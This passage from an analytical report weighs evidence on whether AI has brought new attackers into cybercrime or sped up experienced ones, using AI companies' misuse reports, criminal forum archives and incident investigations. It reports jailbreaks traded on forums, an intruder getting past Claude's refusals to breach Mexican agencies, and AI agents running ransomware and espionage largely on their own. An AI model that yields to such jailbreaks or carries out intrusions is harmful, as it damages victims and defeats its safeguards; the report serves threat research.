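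These findings support the higher-output hypothesis, but the way OpenAI finds its cases makes that result more likely. Of the report's three hacking cases, one involved accounts with apparent links to Russian-speaking criminal groups, and the other two overlapped with espionage campaigns that security companies had already described publicly. OpenAI also acts on tips from other companies, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. An investigator who starts from known groups will find people with existing workflows and seldom come across a student attempting a first break-in. OpenAI's cases are therefore better evidence that experienced attackers use AI for routine work than that newcomers are absent.

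OpenAI's 2026 reports add little about hacking. The February report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers scams, propaganda and an operation that drafted deceptive emails to American officials, but includes no case of malware or intrusion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns. The October report covers Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). A tally of these case studies over time would mostly reflect which investigations OpenAI chose to publish. It would show hacking fading out between 2025 and 2026, when the models were becoming far better at it.

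Google combines its threat-intelligence reporting with the casework of Mandiant, its incident-response business. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It repeats findings from Google's trackers that attackers use models for highly personalised deception and build malware that queries a model while it runs. A third finding is that attackers try to copy commercial models by querying them at length, which concerns theft from AI companies more than attacks on anyone else. This summary shows that each kind of use exists but doesn't give the number of attackers or investigations for any of them.

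Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reached a stronger conclusion than OpenAI's. It covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop (2026), the report found that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations, according to a passage quoted by WDEZ.

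Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree less than it seems. Anthropic's report came out almost a year after OpenAI's, when agents had spread, and the operators in OpenAI's main malware case used ChatGPT to write code but did not run their tools through it. However, the "majority" in Anthropic's report is a majority of the operations that Anthropic chose to describe. Investigators also estimated that such work would have needed a team a year earlier, without comparing it with the work of people who tried it without AI. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

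### The missing denominators

Turning a count of banned accounts into a rate requires a denominator, and the right one depends on the question. To find out whether hacking is becoming a more common use of Claude, we would divide the number of accounts banned for hacking by the number of active accounts. If hacking bans doubled while the number of users tripled, the rate would fall by a third. To find out what share of attackers use AI, we would need the total number of attackers, which nobody knows. To correct for how the 832 accounts were selected, we would need the number of accounts Anthropic banned for hacking in each half of the year, with their risk scores.

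| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | Bans with thin records, other companies' users, results of attacks | No total of hacking bans |
| Anthropic, transparency page | 11.4 million bans in six months | Reasons for the bans | No total of users |
| OpenAI | More than 40 networks in 20 months | Cases it did not publish | None |
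| Verizon | More than 22,000 breaches | Whether the attacker used AI | Breaches, but not AI-assisted ones |
| Mandiant | 500,000 hours of investigations | AI use that left no trace | None for AI use |

The closest available denominator for the 832 accounts is the 2.1 million that Anthropic banned in 2025, which makes them about one in 2,600. That ratio is almost useless for judging how rare hacking is, because the total covers every kind of violation, while the 832 include only the hackers with detailed records.

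The numerators contain errors too. OpenAI places a meaningful share of the activity it examines in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or modify some code could be innocent or criminal. Security professionals who test their clients' defences make many of the same requests as criminal hackers. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals from banned users in the first half of 2026 and granted 42,000, although most of these probably had nothing to do with hacking.

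Later studies will be harder to compare with this one. Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the kinds of accounts that scored highest, which should raise the share of riskier accounts among the bans. It also now blocks some prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as users make them, which may drive some attackers to other models before they leave enough detail to analyse.

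## What do criminals say about AI on their own forums?

AI companies can read what a banned user asked for, but they rarely learn whether the answer helped. Forum users discuss this. They recommend tools, ask for help, complain about wasted money and mock beginners, and archives of their posts begin well before ChatGPT. Researchers who searched these archives found few beginners whom AI had turned into capable attackers, although Anthropic's data on banned accounts seem to conflict with that finding.

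### The Cambridge archive

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025 and contained terms such as "GPT", "Claude" or "vibe coding". Their search terms also included "model" and "prompt", which are common in unrelated conversations, so this total overstates how much criminals talked about AI.

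A program then grouped the threads by subject into 122 topics. The researchers picked out 11 about AI, including coding assistants, the resale of OpenAI credit, and jailbreaks (ways of making a model ignore its safeguards). None of the 11 exceeded 100 threads in a month. But the program left many threads ungrouped, including 43.7 per cent of those on six forum boards devoted to AI. If it missed the same share elsewhere, a topic with 100 threads in its busiest month really had about 178, which is still few for such a large archive. However, the program needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it was most likely to miss a new criminal use of AI that few people had yet discussed.

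The researchers also read 3,203 threads themselves. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 across the program's topics. They selected the other 2,603 by having a language model on their own computers find discussions of coding and hacking with AI.

The model also labelled what each thread was about, but when the researchers read the threads, they found that it had chosen the wrong label almost every time. It marked 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, and that count could be far too high or far too low. About 80 per cent of the threads the model had picked did concern AI and coding, but Hughes and colleagues do not use the finer labels.

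They add that the model's selection alone would have been "wholly misleading". It favoured long discussions of AI-assisted coding because the instructions had asked for them. The random threads contained other, much more common uses of AI that nobody had thought to ask the model to find.

### Who got something out of it

Most people who reported good results could already program. They used chatbots for ordinary tasks, often in their legitimate jobs or hobby projects. One user had tried ten scripts for sorting his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Others said users need to know what to ask for and how to recognise a mistake, which beginners usually don't.

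When people posted malware they had tried to write, experienced users often made fun of them. One user explained how to get DeepSeek to hide known malware from Windows' built-in antivirus software. Another replied that a security analyst dealing with malware like this could go home after an hour's work each day. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability or to make malware much harder to detect. Beginners still did better with ready-made scripts than with AI.

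Safeguards also hindered forum users. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many switched to downloadable models, which developers can't update with new safeguards after download, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse hard enough to limit it at large scale, even though determined users get round them. This protection weakens as downloadable models catch up with the main chatbots.

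AI was most useful to people who already ran automated schemes for very small returns. Some filled websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money, and others sold e-books written by ChatGPT. People running networks of fake social media accounts used it to make their bots look more human. One romance scammer replied to messages in a cloned voice and used a fake face on video calls. These uses raised the output of people already in the business, but much of the work still took hours of editing and copying.

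AI also hurt some of these schemes. Search engines now answer many questions with AI summaries, so fewer people visit spam websites. Some romance scammers thought lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of them.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues extended the data to 10 July 2026, raising the total to 175,290 threads. That works out to about 11,000 threads a month for the seven added months, compared with about 2,600 a month before. The fourfold rise could mean that AI had become an everyday subject, but part of it may come from forums or older threads that the archive added between the two searches. The researchers read only 575 threads by hand for the extension, so the evidence is thinnest for the period when the tools improved most.

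Forum users took up Claude from January mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, legal or not. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools. Other users announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained they could not make money from it. This second group is more relevant to the wider-pool hypothesis. AI may have given some of them an ability they lacked, but the software alone did not bring them customers or victims.

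The University of Edinburgh's announcement of the research, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, sums up the message to industry as "don't panic yet". The headline fits the data up to December 2025 better than it fits the extension, because forum users had plainly taken up AI by July 2026, even if it had not made beginners into capable attackers.

Forum users also worried about losing their day jobs in IT. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push experienced developers into fraud and cybercrime. AI would then add new attackers without lowering the barrier to entry, because they would already have the skills. Counting new attackers would not show which were experienced developers and which were beginners using chatbots.

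### Where fraudsters talk about AI

A second study looks at fraud instead of hacking in general. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a Reddit-style discussion site on the Tor anonymity network. The data run from February 2018 to January 2026, including almost five years before ChatGPT's release. The researchers sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud and searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including product names, "LLM" and "deepfake".

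| Stage | What people discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Defrauding banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
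| Extraction | Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community accounted for 62 per cent of the 1,102 mentions of AI. Across all nine communities, mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to about 29 a month afterwards. Even so, AI came up in only 0.3 per cent of posts and comments.

People hardly mentioned AI when discussing how to defraud a bank or launder the proceeds. These two communities are small, but their size does not fully explain the low counts. If they had mentioned AI as often as the other communities outside hacking, the bank fraud community would have had about nine mentions instead of three, and the laundering community about 16 instead of five. The first mention in the laundering community came 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

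Sundriyal and colleagues write that their findings "only partially corroborate" the common claim that AI lowers barriers and lets more people carry out attacks. Interest in AI rose sharply where people learn to hack, which fits the claim, but there is no sign that AI has changed the later stages, where fraudsters make their money.

Fraudsters may use AI in the later stages without talking about it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a bank has little reason to tell a forum. 71.6 per cent of accounts posted about only one stage, so a person who learned to use AI in the hacking community may have defrauded a bank without posting in the banking one. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that their data cannot show whether AI is of little use in the later stages, has not yet reached them, or is used there but not mentioned.

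The replies to AI posts suggest that users had grown used to the subject. In the communities that trade in stolen cards, posts about AI received a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, AI posts received about as many comments as other posts.

### The market for criminal chatbots

If criminal chatbots such as WormGPT worked well, a beginner would no longer need to outwit the safeguards on ChatGPT.

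*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers 163 threads from 21 forums, dating from January to July 2025. Participants named 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. The most mentioned of these products, WormGPT, appeared in 13 threads, compared with 32 for ChatGPT. Many users suspected that the criminal products were scams or jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots. Others feared that sellers could use a chatbot to steal from their customers. The paper concludes that criminals were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

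According to Hughes and colleagues, sellers who claimed to have developed a much-reported criminal chatbot wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could do as well with a known jailbreak. Interest in such products on the forums has declined since early 2024. Most of the earlier discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking.

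Counting brands exaggerates the size of the market. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Lin and colleagues found that 212 criminal AI services relied on just eight underlying ones. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7, describes most current products as repackaged public models or frauds. WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, and later products that use the name share none of its code.

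Rapid7 nevertheless says these tools reduce the skill attackers need. Its evidence is mainly sellers' advertisements, which show whom the sellers hope to attract but not what their customers manage to do. The company also sells security services, so it has less reason than the university researchers to downplay the threat.

A smaller, more practical trade involves uncensored models, which anyone can download with the safeguards removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found only 32 listings involving such models among 16,106 collected from three forums. Twenty of the 32 promoted finished products, and the others included free instructions for running a model at home. People who can follow the instructions have little need to buy anything, so few sales do not necessarily mean little use.

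Criminals trade more actively in access to legitimate AI services. In one thread that Dupont and colleagues collected, a seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Hughes and colleagues also describe a lively resale market and, since January 2026, a growing number of fake offers of access to Claude. Fraudsters probably make these fake offers because there is demand for real access.

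### What does silence prove?

The case that AI has not widened the pool of attackers rests largely on the lack of a developed trade in AI attack services on criminal forums. Criminals have previously built a trade around each useful new tool, with customer support and guides for beginners. Hughes and colleagues argue that a similar trade would have appeared by now if AI had opened cybercrime to novices. They found people exchanging jailbreaks and selling AI accounts, but not the tested prompts, attack guides and support services they would have expected.

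The forum studies also have something close to a control. AI did help with spam and fake accounts, and users there wrote detailed instructions for one another. The same method therefore detected a real change in one part of the underground while finding little in another.

How strongly the silence counts against a wave of newcomers depends on how likely such a wave would have been to leave traces. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a wave is as likely as not, and suppose that even without one there is a 10 per cent chance of a visible trade in AI attack guides, because sellers exploit hype. The table gives the probability the observer should assign to a wave after a search finds no such trade.

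| Chance that a real wave would produce a visible trade | Belief in the wave after finding no trade |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 30% | 44% |

If there were a 90 per cent chance that criminals would discuss such a change on their forums, their silence would be strong evidence that it hasn't happened, but at 30 per cent it would be little evidence either way. The objections to this argument are reasons to think the chance is lower.

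Forum data may miss people who learn from a chatbot and never visit a forum. The boys in the Japanese eSIM case met through online games and wrote their program with generative AI. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers want company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot can't give them, as much as they want instruction. But they observed this among people who had joined a forum, so their data would miss people who prefer to work alone.

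The objection is weaker for crimes committed for money. A chatbot can write a program, but it does not supply stolen logins, a ransomware brand or someone to launder the proceeds. Someone who wants these still has to deal with other criminals, and some of those dealings should leave a record. A teenager who breaks into a company for fun may not need any of them.

Many of those dealings now take place on other platforms, such as Telegram. Flare Systems, which supplied the data for Dupont and colleagues, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from forums and marketplaces in November 2025. It also reported more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels. Even if the Telegram figure covers the whole month, that is about 50 times the number of forum and marketplace posts. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) followed people who sell attacks that flood websites with traffic, and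 found that they kept in touch with customers mainly on Telegram. Their Discord channels had fewer subscribers, and Discord often banned those channels quickly.

These places are also harder to study. *TeleHunt* (2026) describes Telegram groups that admit members only by invitation or administrator approval, and slang that makes the open groups difficult to find. Discord communities rely on similar insider language, according to *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026). In *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web*, Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues (2026) followed 25,065 dark-web sites from 2020 to 2026 and found a steady level of material about AI-generated images and videos. They warn that when a topic declines on these sites, the people discussing it may have moved to Telegram.

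Forum users complain of falling traffic and an ageing membership, and Hughes and colleagues accept that forums may be losing importance. But they argue that forums are still large markets and that useful methods would spread back to them from Telegram or Discord. That is plausible for a method that people have used for a year or two, but less convincing for one that appeared in spring 2026, because the data end in July and leave little time for it to spread.

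The remaining objection is that people who succeed with AI keep quiet about it. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum users may share common knowledge while withholding whatever gives them an advantage. However, sellers have every reason to advertise a working AI tool, and forum users gain status by showing off. But threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to users having worked out how to do it. A low number of threads may therefore mean that a method failed or that it became routine.

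Experts have more reason than beginners to keep quiet about how they use AI. A crew that uses a model to find a flaw in a popular firewall loses its advantage as soon as it tells anyone, whereas a beginner has little to protect and usually needs help. The forums are therefore better evidence against the claim that AI has created more attackers than against the claim that it has made skilled attackers more capable. Judging by the forums, the chatbots and first coding agents of 2023 to 2025 are unlikely to have brought in large numbers of novices who then traded on open forums. The forums are much weaker evidence about people who don't use them, and about anything since January 2026.

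The choice of forums also affects what researchers find. Of the 163 threads that Dupont and colleagues studied, 73 came from XSS and Exploit.in, which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers also left out discussions of AI-made pornography, partly because these came mostly from low-level hacking forums. Both choices make sense for studying how criminals adopt a new technology, but they shift the sample away from beginners. Some participants were probably not criminals, since security analysts join these forums under false identities and have to post to keep their cover.

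### What forums could still measure

Researchers could learn more about newcomers by counting what people do on forums than by searching for what they say about AI. CrimeBB's data goes back more than 15 years, so researchers could compare recent activity with a long period before ChatGPT.

Most new forum accounts are weak evidence that more people are entering the business. On Dread, the typical account that posted about fewer than three stages of fraud was active for less than a day. It would be better to follow everyone who joined in a given month and count how many were still active six months later, or had sold something. Suppose 1,000 people joined in one month of 2021 and 50 of them went on to sell something. If 1,500 joined in the same month of 2026 and 75 became sellers, more people may be entering the business. If only 50 did, the forum has gained curious visitors. Repeat accounts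 and automated posts would distort both counts, and Hughes and colleagues report that AI-written posts are already a nuisance.

The number of beginners' questions is harder to interpret, because AI could raise or lower it. AI could bring in more newcomers, who would ask more questions, but a newcomer with a chatbot has less need to ask anyone. The topics of the questions would be more informative. If AI had removed the programming obstacle, fewer beginners would ask how to write a script, and more would ask where to buy logins or how to cash out. The complaints in 2026 about finished programs that earn nothing are an early hint of this change, though many of those programs may have been legal.

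Prices could help too. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) covers the trade on Exploit.in in crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus software, from January 2020 to August 2025, nearly three years on each side of ChatGPT's release. If AI let customers disguise malware themselves, sellers of the simplest crypters should have had to cut their prices. But the study found only 491 relevant threads, about seven a month, so a price series would be rough. Prices also fall when more sellers enter the market. Hughes and colleagues saw forum users complaining in 2026 that prices for software work were dropping, which could mean that customers now do the work themselves or that more people with AI tools are offering it.

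Comparing the markets for simple programming and stolen logins would help show whether AI is bringing in new attackers or helping existing ones work faster. Because AI can replace simple programming but not stolen logins, an influx of newcomers should make simple code cheaper and increase demand for logins. Existing attackers working faster would also buy more logins, so researchers would need to count the separate buyers too. A rise in their number would suggest more newcomers, while more orders from the same buyers would suggest that existing attackers are doing more.

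## Do investigated attacks show novices doing more, or experts doing new things?

Forum archives and AI companies' logs contain a lot of information about what attackers want from AI but little about how their attacks turn out. Investigators who reconstruct a single break-in can often learn its outcome, and they can usually tell what AI contributed from the commands and files the attacker left behind. They have a much harder time judging what the attacker could have done without AI, because most attackers in these cases remain unidentified.

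### Newcomers who hand over the work

In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a seller who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. It concluded that the seller depended on Claude to write working malware and could not have built essential parts, such as the encryption, alone. Anthropic could read the seller's requests, which are better evidence of a person's ability than the style of a finished program. If its judgement is right, AI let an unskilled person start supplying ransomware, much as FunkSec's inexperienced members apparently did. The seller's customers gained less, because ransomware code was already cheap or free and they still had to get into a company's network.

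The attacker in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) delegated far more. The report describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. An AI agent got into an internet-facing server through a publicly known flaw, searched it for passwords and attacked a second server that held a live database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. When one login failed, the agent had a working fix in 31 seconds. Clark writes that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated, but concludes that carrying out a ransomware attack now takes only the money to run an agent.

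The extortion was badly botched. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in developers' manuals but also belongs to an active wallet, so Clark cannot tell whether the model recalled it from its training data or the operator controls it. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel took these mistakes as signs of an amateur and stressed that a person still directed the agent.

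Walton may well be right, but the agent made the mistakes, and an experienced criminal who failed to check its work could have had the same result. The operator may also have supplied the administrator's password that the agent used to log in to the database. Clark does not know where the password came from, but if the operator bought it, AI handled only the steps that followed. The database was also open to the internet, so the agent did not have to get through a defended company network.

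The case is good evidence that a person with little skill can now destroy data on neglected systems, but much weaker evidence that such a person can earn a living from ransomware. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* went further than Sysdig's findings by reporting that the agents had negotiated with the victim. Clark describes only a ransom note with a contact address.

### The intruder in Mexico

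Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into nine Mexican government agencies with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's own records from servers used in the campaign. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts in them, which led to 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Claude generated and ran about 75 per cent of the remote hacking activity. It also puts the number of stolen identities at 195 million, which is more than Mexico's population, so the count probably includes duplicates, businesses or people who have died.

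The accounts disagree about whether the attacker was one person or a small group. Live Science describes a small group, and Check Point one operator. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes "a single capable operator" who directed every stage. Claude refused some requests, and the attacker needed about 40 minutes to get round the refusals. Nobody has identified the attacker, so nobody can check CSIS's judgment of their skill against their earlier career. If CSIS is right, the campaign is an example of higher output, because AI let one skilled attacker do as much as a team.

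The same intruder's attack on a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area bears more directly on skill. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 files from the attack, mostly AI-written scripts. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, says the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment and had not set out to attack any. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server linking that network to the plant's control systems and rated it a valuable target. Claude then tried long lists of likely passwords on the server, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the plant's controls.

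*AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats* (Underhill, 2026) summarises a report from the security vendor ThreatDown that uses the episode as an example of AI lowering the barrier to sophisticated attacks. The evidence supports the narrower claim that AI drew the attacker's attention to a target they would probably have overlooked, and researched it for them. The attempt failed before the attacker needed to know anything about running a water system, so the case cannot show whether AI would have supplied that knowledge. Dragos writes that current models add no new industrial capabilities. If the attacker had gone on to manipulate the plant, this would have been strong evidence that AI raises the ceiling on what attackers can do, since few hackers can do that.

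### What AI added for experienced groups

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Code had carried out most of the tasks in a spying campaign, from scouting targets to copying their data, and linked the campaign to the Chinese state. Independent researchers disputed the report because Anthropic published none of the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the activity.

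Check Point notes that the Mexican intruder used a similar arrangement a few months later, and in that case outsiders recovered the records. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't confirm its details. State hackers had already run campaigns of this kind by hand for years. Even if every detail of the account is true, AI reduced the human work the campaign took, and nothing made public suggests that the group reached targets it could not have reached before.

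The best candidate for an attack in which AI extended what experts can do came in May 2026, when Google reported that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet. According to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, Google judged it likely that AI had both discovered the flaw, which let attackers bypass two-step login, and produced the exploit. In a statement reposted in Backlist's *Google reports first AI-developed zero-day exploit seen in the wild* (2026), Google added that the criminals had planned a large-scale attack and that Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented it.

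Few criminals find zero-days, so an AI that finds them would add to what most criminals can do. But some criminal groups were using zero-days before capable AI existed. Google's summary does not identify the criminals in this case, so it is unclear whether AI let them do something they could not have done themselves. If Google did prevent the attack, there is also no outcome to examine.

Ransomware groups have mostly used AI for routine work. In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described attacks on British schools by the 3AM group. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, a person apparently chose the objectives while an AI agent ran the commands, read the results and retried whatever failed. The attackers used legitimate tools, most of them built into Windows, for everything except encrypting the files. Bitdefender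 inferred the agent's role from the commands, which included an error typical of writing from memory without checking the manual. People make such errors too, so this is weaker evidence than the recovered prompts in the Mexican case.

Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, gives a similar assessment in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026). He says ransomware groups have used AI to work faster, for instance to sort stolen data and open negotiations, but the overall process of an attack has not changed.

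CSIS suggests that moderately skilled attackers gain the most. They can spot a model's mistakes, which beginners often miss, but lack the staff of an elite group. The Mexican intruder fits this pattern if CSIS has described them correctly. The most skilled attackers may gain less. When the Russian state group APT28 built a language model into its malware, the security company CrowdStrike found no meaningful improvement in effectiveness or sophistication.

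CSIS also cites CrowdStrike's figure of an 89 per cent rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. Like the ransomware paper's 80 per cent figure, it describes the attackers rather than the attacks.

Experienced developers can also pass their gains on to people with less skill. Check Point describes EvilTokens, the phishing service, as an AI system that customers can use without knowing anything about AI. It searches a victim's stolen emails for upcoming payments and drafts fraudulent messages in the victim's style. The NCSC expected AI to reach novices through services like this. But nobody has published who EvilTokens' customers are, and experienced fraudsters have at least as much use for such a service as beginners.

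### Why published cases are unusual

One well-documented attack can show that a kind of attack is possible but not how often it happens, and publicity makes unusual cases look common. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year AI enables five novices to break into companies, while 500 experienced criminals use AI for routine parts of their attacks. Security firms write about four of the novices, because the story is new, and five of the experienced criminals. Novices then make up four of the nine published cases, or 44 per cent, but only 1 per cent of the attackers who used AI.

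Sysdig, Google and Bitdefender each presented their case as the first of its kind, which strengthens this effect. The tenth such attack would get much less attention, so the number of published cases could fall while the number of attacks rose.

The way each case came to light also matters.

| Case | How it came to light | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, August 2025 | Anthropic's records of its own users | Anthropic |
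| Spying campaign, November 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring of its own service | Anthropic |
| Mexican agencies, February 2026 | Attacker's records on recovered servers | Gambit Security |
| Criminal zero-day, May 2026 | Google's threat research | Google |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Commands captured on the first server | Sysdig |
| 3AM and the schools, November 2026 | Analysis of the attackers' commands | Bitdefender |

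Check Point found that all the operations in its digest came to light through the attackers' own security mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. The published cases therefore largely leave out attackers who cover their tracks or run a downloaded model on their own machines, and overrepresent careless beginners. Clark's account mentions text "planted" for the agent to read, which suggests that JadePuffer's first server was a decoy set up by researchers. Decoys mostly catch attackers who try any exposed machine, and would rarely record a group that picks its victims carefully.

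The publishers also have something to gain. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* notes that Gambit had announced $61 million in funding the week before the story broke. A start-up in that position is likely to publicise a dramatic case, but this doesn't cast doubt on the records Gambit recovered, which Dragos also examined.

### Flaws exploited before a fix exists

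If AI has made expert attackers more capable, larger datasets should also show signs of it. Attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws should exploit them sooner and use more zero-days.

Mandiant estimates the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation of the flaw. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, so on average exploitation began a week before the fix. This does not by itself show that attackers have become much better, because a few extreme cases could produce the same mean. For example, if 59 flaws averaged zero days and spies had secretly used one more for 420 days before its fix, the mean for all 60 would be minus seven. Long secret campaigns do occur. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for an average of 393 days.

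The start date also depends on how far back investigators look. In September 2025, criminals using the Cl0p brand began sending extortion emails to users of Oracle's business software. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) traces the exploitation to 9 August and suspicious activity to 10 July. Better forensic work can therefore make attackers look faster even when their behaviour has not changed.

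The counts of zero-days by Charrier and colleagues show no clear break.

| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |

The total for 2025 is below that for 2023 and within the range of 60 to 100 seen since 2021. Half of the increase from 2024 came from mobile devices, where the count rose from nine to 15. Researchers found more complete chains of flaws that year, and each flaw in a chain counts separately.

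Criminals used nine zero-days in 2025, up from five in 2024, but with counts this small, chance alone often produces a difference of four. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could link only 42 of the 90 flaws to any kind of attacker, so a few more successful attributions could also change the comparison.

A criminal group that overlaps with Evil Corp, a long-established Russian gang, used a zero-day to break into networks in July 2025, the first time Google had seen it do so. This could mean the group had become more capable, but other attackers were exploiting the same flaw at the same time, so it may have obtained the exploit from someone else. Charrier and colleagues also describe Chinese espionage groups sharing exploits, and companies that sell spyware to governments accounted for 18 of the 42 attributed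 zero-days. Trade and sharing let more attackers use zero-days without AI.

### When defenders use AI too

Defenders now use AI to find flaws, which affects the same statistics. Check Point says Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system for about $20,000 in computing. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed 1,235 flaws in one monthly update, which Infosecurity Magazine called another record. AI-assisted searches may partly explain the number.

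The number of zero-days falls when defenders fix flaws before any attacker finds them, but the recorded number rises when defenders search more thoroughly for attacks in progress. Each fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack organisations that are slow to install it.

A large increase in fixes can make attackers look slower as they speed up. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws in a year, half of them 30 days before the fix and half 16 days after it, so the mean time from fix to exploitation is minus seven days. The next year, the same pattern repeats, but AI also helps defenders fix many more flaws, and attackers exploit 100 of these two days after the fix. The mean rises to minus 2.5 days, although attackers have become much quicker at using published fixes.

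Individual flaws can show more directly how quickly attackers work. Check Point cites one that attackers exploited within 12 hours of the public warning, when no attack code was available. It considers this consistent with attackers using AI to build an exploit from the warning. A skilled person might also do this without AI, so researchers would need to compare many similar flaws from before and after capable AI became available.

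### How attackers get in

If AI had transformed one stage of attacks, the ways attackers get into networks should have shifted towards it. In the 2025 investigations covered by Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws, which accounted for 32 per cent of cases where investigators could identify the method. Exploits have led the list for six years running, since before ChatGPT's release. According to ComplexDiscovery, IBM's 2026 threat report also ranks them first, at 40 per cent of incidents in IBM's own data.

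Email phishing, which AI should have helped most, fell from 22 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023, 14 per cent in 2024 and 6 per cent in 2025. Part of the last drop may be because Mandiant refined its categories to separate email phishing from voice phishing, in which the attacker phones the victim. Voice phishing accounted for 11 per cent of cases in 2025, so the two together made up 17 per cent, the same as email phishing alone in 2023.

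Cloned voices do not appear to explain the growth in phone calls, because Mandiant defines this kind of phishing by a live person who steers the conversation. Its main examples are groups that persuaded employees to approve access to company data or talked help desks into resetting passwords. These attacks rely on a confident caller, and LAPSUS$ used the same skills before generative AI.

In Mandiant's data, the median time between a specialist's break-in and the handover of access to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's explanation, which doesn't involve AI, is that the specialists now often install the second group's malware during the first infection instead of advertising the access on a forum. Only 9 per cent of the incidents followed this model, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

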